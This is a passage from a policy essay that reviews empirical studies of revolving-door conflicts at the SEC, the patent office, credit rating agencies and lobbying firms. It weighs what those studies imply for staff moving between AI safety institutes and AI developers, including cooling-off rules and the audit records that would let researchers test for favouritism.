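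As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms looked much like the rest, except that they collected more in cases where the SEC got any money. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. An increase in the new employer's SEC work from the 50th to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, and with increases of about 7 per cent each in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of a charge against the chief executive. Favours and skill would both be worth most to these firms, so the tougher enforcement by lawyers who joined them supports the skill prediction.

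On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined the specialist firms were weaker if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, contacts may be worth more than courtroom skill.

Perhaps the best lawyers win more and also get the best offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for law school and experience, which only partly addresses this. A bigger limitation is that their data begin after the SEC had decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a firm could have dropped the investigation before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates but never charges. *Dangerous Liaisons*, by the watchdog group POGO, made this criticism of an academic study that was probably an early version of this one. deHaan and colleagues checked indirectly by looking at heavily reported cases,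 which would be hard to drop, so a lenient lawyer would have to bring weaker charges instead. They found no sign of that, but they agree that they could not test the choice of targets itself.

### Separating favours from skill at the patent office

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Supervisors must review these decisions but mostly approve them without close scrutiny. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can join a law firm at a starting salary of up to $160,000. In their working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, last revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

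Simply comparing grant rates would be misleading. An examiner may approve many of a firm's applications because she is generous to everyone, or because the firm writes good applications. The researchers ruled out these explanations one at a time.

The office sends each application to a small specialist unit, which assigns it to one of its examiners more or less at random. An examiner therefore can't please a firm by picking out its easiest cases.

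Next they accounted for how generous each examiner was in general and how well each firm's applications usually did. The average grant rate was 63 in 100. Suppose an examiner named Priya grants 70 in 100 applications from other firms, 7 points above average, and other examiners grant 68 in 100 applications from a law firm called Marsh & Cole, 5 points above average. If only those two differences mattered, Priya would grant about 75 in 100 of Marsh & Cole's applications (63 + 7 + 5). Suppose she instead grants 83 and later goes to work there. Her generosity and the quality of the firm's applications can't explain the extra 8 points. In the real data, the unexplained gap was about 8.5 points.

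But Priya might just like Marsh & Cole, or have noticed that the applications it happened to send her were unusually good. So the researchers looked for patterns that only an interest in a job would produce:

- Examiners also favoured firms in the same postcode as their future employer, by about 5 points, although those firms never hired them. People often choose jobs by location, so these were firms they might have joined.
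- The gap for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones.
- Examiners who later left for private practice granted more patents to firms near their old universities, which is where such examiners tend to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

They also checked whether the extra patents were good. Inventors and examiners cite earlier patents that matter to a new one, so researchers often use citations as a rough measure of quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations. If Priya had been recognising good work, the patents she granted to Marsh & Cole should have been cited at least as often as the others.

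This is the most convincing evidence of favouritism in the four main studies. But the other patents these examiners granted received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better than those who stayed, except when dealing with potential employers. There is also no evidence of deals in the data, though Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that favouritism doesn't require one, since an examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

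### Rating analysts and their next employers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and their analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. An American law passed in 2010 made agencies disclose these moves. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Every agency should raise its rating when a company's finances improve, so if only the agency whose analyst is about to join the company raises it, the analyst's influence is a more likely explanation than the company's finances.

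A study of credit rating analysts found that those who left gave their future employers inflated ratings before switching jobs, but found no sign that they inflated ratings for other companies. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings usually vary), which would be hard to see in any single case. The study's method only works when a second agency without the same conflict rates the same company.

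*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) found a more favourable result for analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans together. Investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of a bank job rose. But according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the Moody's analysts in the study got worse at rating their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's. Both studies of analysts suggest that work done in the last months before a move needs the closest checking.

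### When the senator leaves

The evidence on contacts comes from American lobbying. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. They used lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008 to estimate how much revenue each lobbyist brought in, then looked at how that revenue changed when the politician left office. The lobbyist's ability and knowledge of Congress stay the same when a former boss leaves, so if revenue drops at that moment, the lost connection is probably the cause.

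When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator each brought in 24 per cent less revenue. At the median, this was a loss of about $182,000 a year in contracts, not in the lobbyist's own pay. The fall came in the first six months, with no sign of an earlier decline, and revenue was still down by 20 per cent three years later. Lobbyists who had worked for a member of the Senate Finance Committee lost 36 per cent. There was no significant effect for senators outside the two most powerful committees.

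Only 88 lobbyists in the sample had worked for a senator who then left office. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also have no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money. The lobbyists kept three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, so they must have been selling something besides access to that senator, whether expertise or other contacts.

The result supports the worry about the contacts Matt Clifford took to Anthropic, though it also suggests that some of those contacts had lost value when the prime minister changed.

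### Loyalty to an old employer

The studies so far are mainly about people leaving government. The opposite concern applies to many people at AI safety institutes, who came from the companies they now test. In a smaller sample of SEC lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest.

A newer study by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee, published in 2026, examined SEC accountants who had previously worked at accounting firms. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, these staff were less likely to flag errors in a company's accounts if their old firm was its auditor. Someone from Deloitte, for example, was less likely to flag errors in accounts that Deloitte had audited.

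This bias appeared even when the accountant had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the old firm, Toynbee said in the McCombs School of Business interview *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* She said the bias faded after several years at the SEC. UK AISI hires some of its specialists for only 24 months, so they may leave before losing the habits of their old company. Besides requiring an initial recusal, an institute could pair a new recruit with someone who never worked at the recruit's old company.

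Some loyalties may come from a whole profession rather than one employer. An article on ProMarket traced the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers. None of those working there in 2015 had left to do traditional work suing companies on behalf of shareholders, and only five of those working there in 2019 had done such work before. The article suggests this may be "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's way of thinking without anyone offering them anything. Lawyers who have only worked alongside defence firms may find defence arguments more natural. If an institute's researchers all come from three or four AI companies, they may likewise agree too easily about which risks are serious.

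### What cooling-off rules might cost

None of these studies compares an agency before and after it introduced a cooling-off period. The researchers draw different lessons for such rules, partly because they studied different problems. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think a cooling-off period could make lobbying much less attractive to former officials, because connections lose value when a politician leaves office. Tabakovic and Wollmann are more cautious, warning that barring examiners from the jobs that suit them best could deter talented people from joining the patent office. They add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

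It is uncertain whether such rules deter recruits. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more or struggle to attract the best lawyers if it closed the revolving door. Their reasoning is sensible, but they did not test it. Agencies seem to share the concern. POGO reported that the SEC had exempted certain senior employees from a cooling-off period that would have limited their work before the agency.

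The nearest evidence comes from Wall Street, where American regulators made investment banks change how they handled conflicts of interest among the analysts who recommend shares in 2003. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) found that top-ranked analysts then left at a higher rate. According to a summary by the Rotman School of Management, their departure rate rose from 5.1 per cent to 11.8 per cent, while the rate at firms that weren't investment banks did not change. The quality of the information that investors received also fell. Conflict rules can therefore drive away good people, but these were well-paid analysts leaving jobs they already had. The study doesn't measure how many researchers would refuse a job at an AI institute because of a one-year wait afterwards.

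The length of a cooling-off period may matter less than what it forbids. A ban on contacting former colleagues removes most of the value of a recruit's connections but lets the company use her skill. It might even encourage officials to be tougher on companies while in office, since skill would be the main thing they could later offer an employer. A ban on taking the job denies the company both, and is more likely to deter applicants. The two-year limits on Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, were mostly restrictions on contact, and he was still able to take the job at Anthropic. A contact ban would not stop a tester from favouring a company in the hope of an offer, so an institute would also need to take her off that company's models once she starts looking for work.

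### How well the findings fit AI institutes

Whether the revolving door does harm depends on the agency, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). AI safety institutes differ from all the agencies above, and some of the differences suggest the revolving door would do more harm there, while others suggest it would do less.

SEC lawyers and patent examiners who leave their agencies mostly join law firms. A defence firm isn't harmed when an SEC lawyer wins heavy damages from a company, and may see the win only as a sign of skill. Someone who leaves an AI institute is more likely to join the developer itself, which a bad report would hurt. A closer comparison is with credit analysts who joined companies they had rated, and those analysts favoured their future employers.

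AI developers, however, need people who can break a model's safeguards, and they learn who is good at it because institutes send them the results. A tester can therefore show skill and do a developer a favour with the same piece of work. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in a model made by Halden, the invented developer in which Ruth held shares. Halden now knows how good the tester is, and if the tester then argues for leaving the flaw out of the public report, that also helps the company. A researcher who counted only the flaws the tester found would conclude that the tester was tough on developers.

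A patent examiner can grant a patent almost alone, while institutes tend to test models in teams, so a colleague may notice if someone hides a result. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that layers of review limit what biased staff can do at the SEC, and that the directors who set its agenda pose the larger risk. The same is probably true of AI institutes. But the four main studies cover trial lawyers, examiners, analysts and lobbyists, so they provide the least evidence about people in the positions of Ian Hogarth, Elizabeth Kelly and Henry de Zoete.

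Voluntary access would also complicate a study, because it gives even staff who plan to stay for life a reason to be lenient with companies. Researchers who compared staff who left with those who stayed might then find no difference and wrongly conclude that the institute was tough on every company.

Companies can also influence an institute without hiring anyone from it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. The last applies directly to institutes, which know little about how companies train their models. The interviews record expert opinion and don't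 measure how often each method works. If the experts are right, even a perfect rule on the jobs officials take after leaving would not affect the most common forms of influence.

Overall, the research supports scrutinizing particular moments and relationships more than avoiding people from industry. Officials who left were often as good at their jobs as their colleagues, or better. Problems appeared when officials dealt with a likely next employer, were near the end of their time in office, or had recently arrived from a previous employer.

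### Records that would allow a similar test

Nobody outside an AI institute could repeat the patent study today. Institutes publish some of their findings but generally not who tested which model or what the first draft concluded. A useful set of records would contain:

- for each test, the names of the people who ran it and approved the report, and how the institute chose them;
- each finding and its severity as the testers first wrote it, before the developer or a minister saw it, with any later changes and the reasons for them;
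- what the institute published, what it withheld, and who decided;
- each person's earlier employers, shareholdings and recusals, the date of any first talk about a new job, and where they went next.

Most of this could stay confidential. An independent auditor or an academic with security clearance could link the records and publish only the totals. Some career information is already public, because the Civil Service Commission names certain specialists whom UK AISI hired without open competition. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of the lawyers they studied through legal directories, court records, professional networking sites and freedom-of-information requests, so finding people's later jobs is possible, though tedious.

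The records would be more useful if institutes changed how they test models. If they chose testers at random from those qualified, the records would share the patent office's main advantage. If a second institute tested the same model separately, its results would provide a benchmark like the one for credit ratings. UK AISI and the American centre have already assessed Kimi K3 together, but a joint report can't serve as a check unless each institute first records its own conclusions. Researchers would also need to measure who turned out to be right, for example by checking whether attackers later got past safeguards that the institute had judged strong.

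The small number of tests would still be a problem. By a standard statistical calculation, a researcher would need nearly 500 decisions about future employers and as many about other companies to reliably detect a gap as large as the one at the patent office. An institute that made 50 such decisions a year would take about 19 years to collect them, even if they were split evenly between the two groups. Several institutes could pool their records, or a researcher could count individual findings instead of whole reports, though findings about the same model are too closely related to count as fully separate evidence. For some years, a careful audit of the few cases in which a tester joined a company soon after testing its model would probably reveal more than statistics could.
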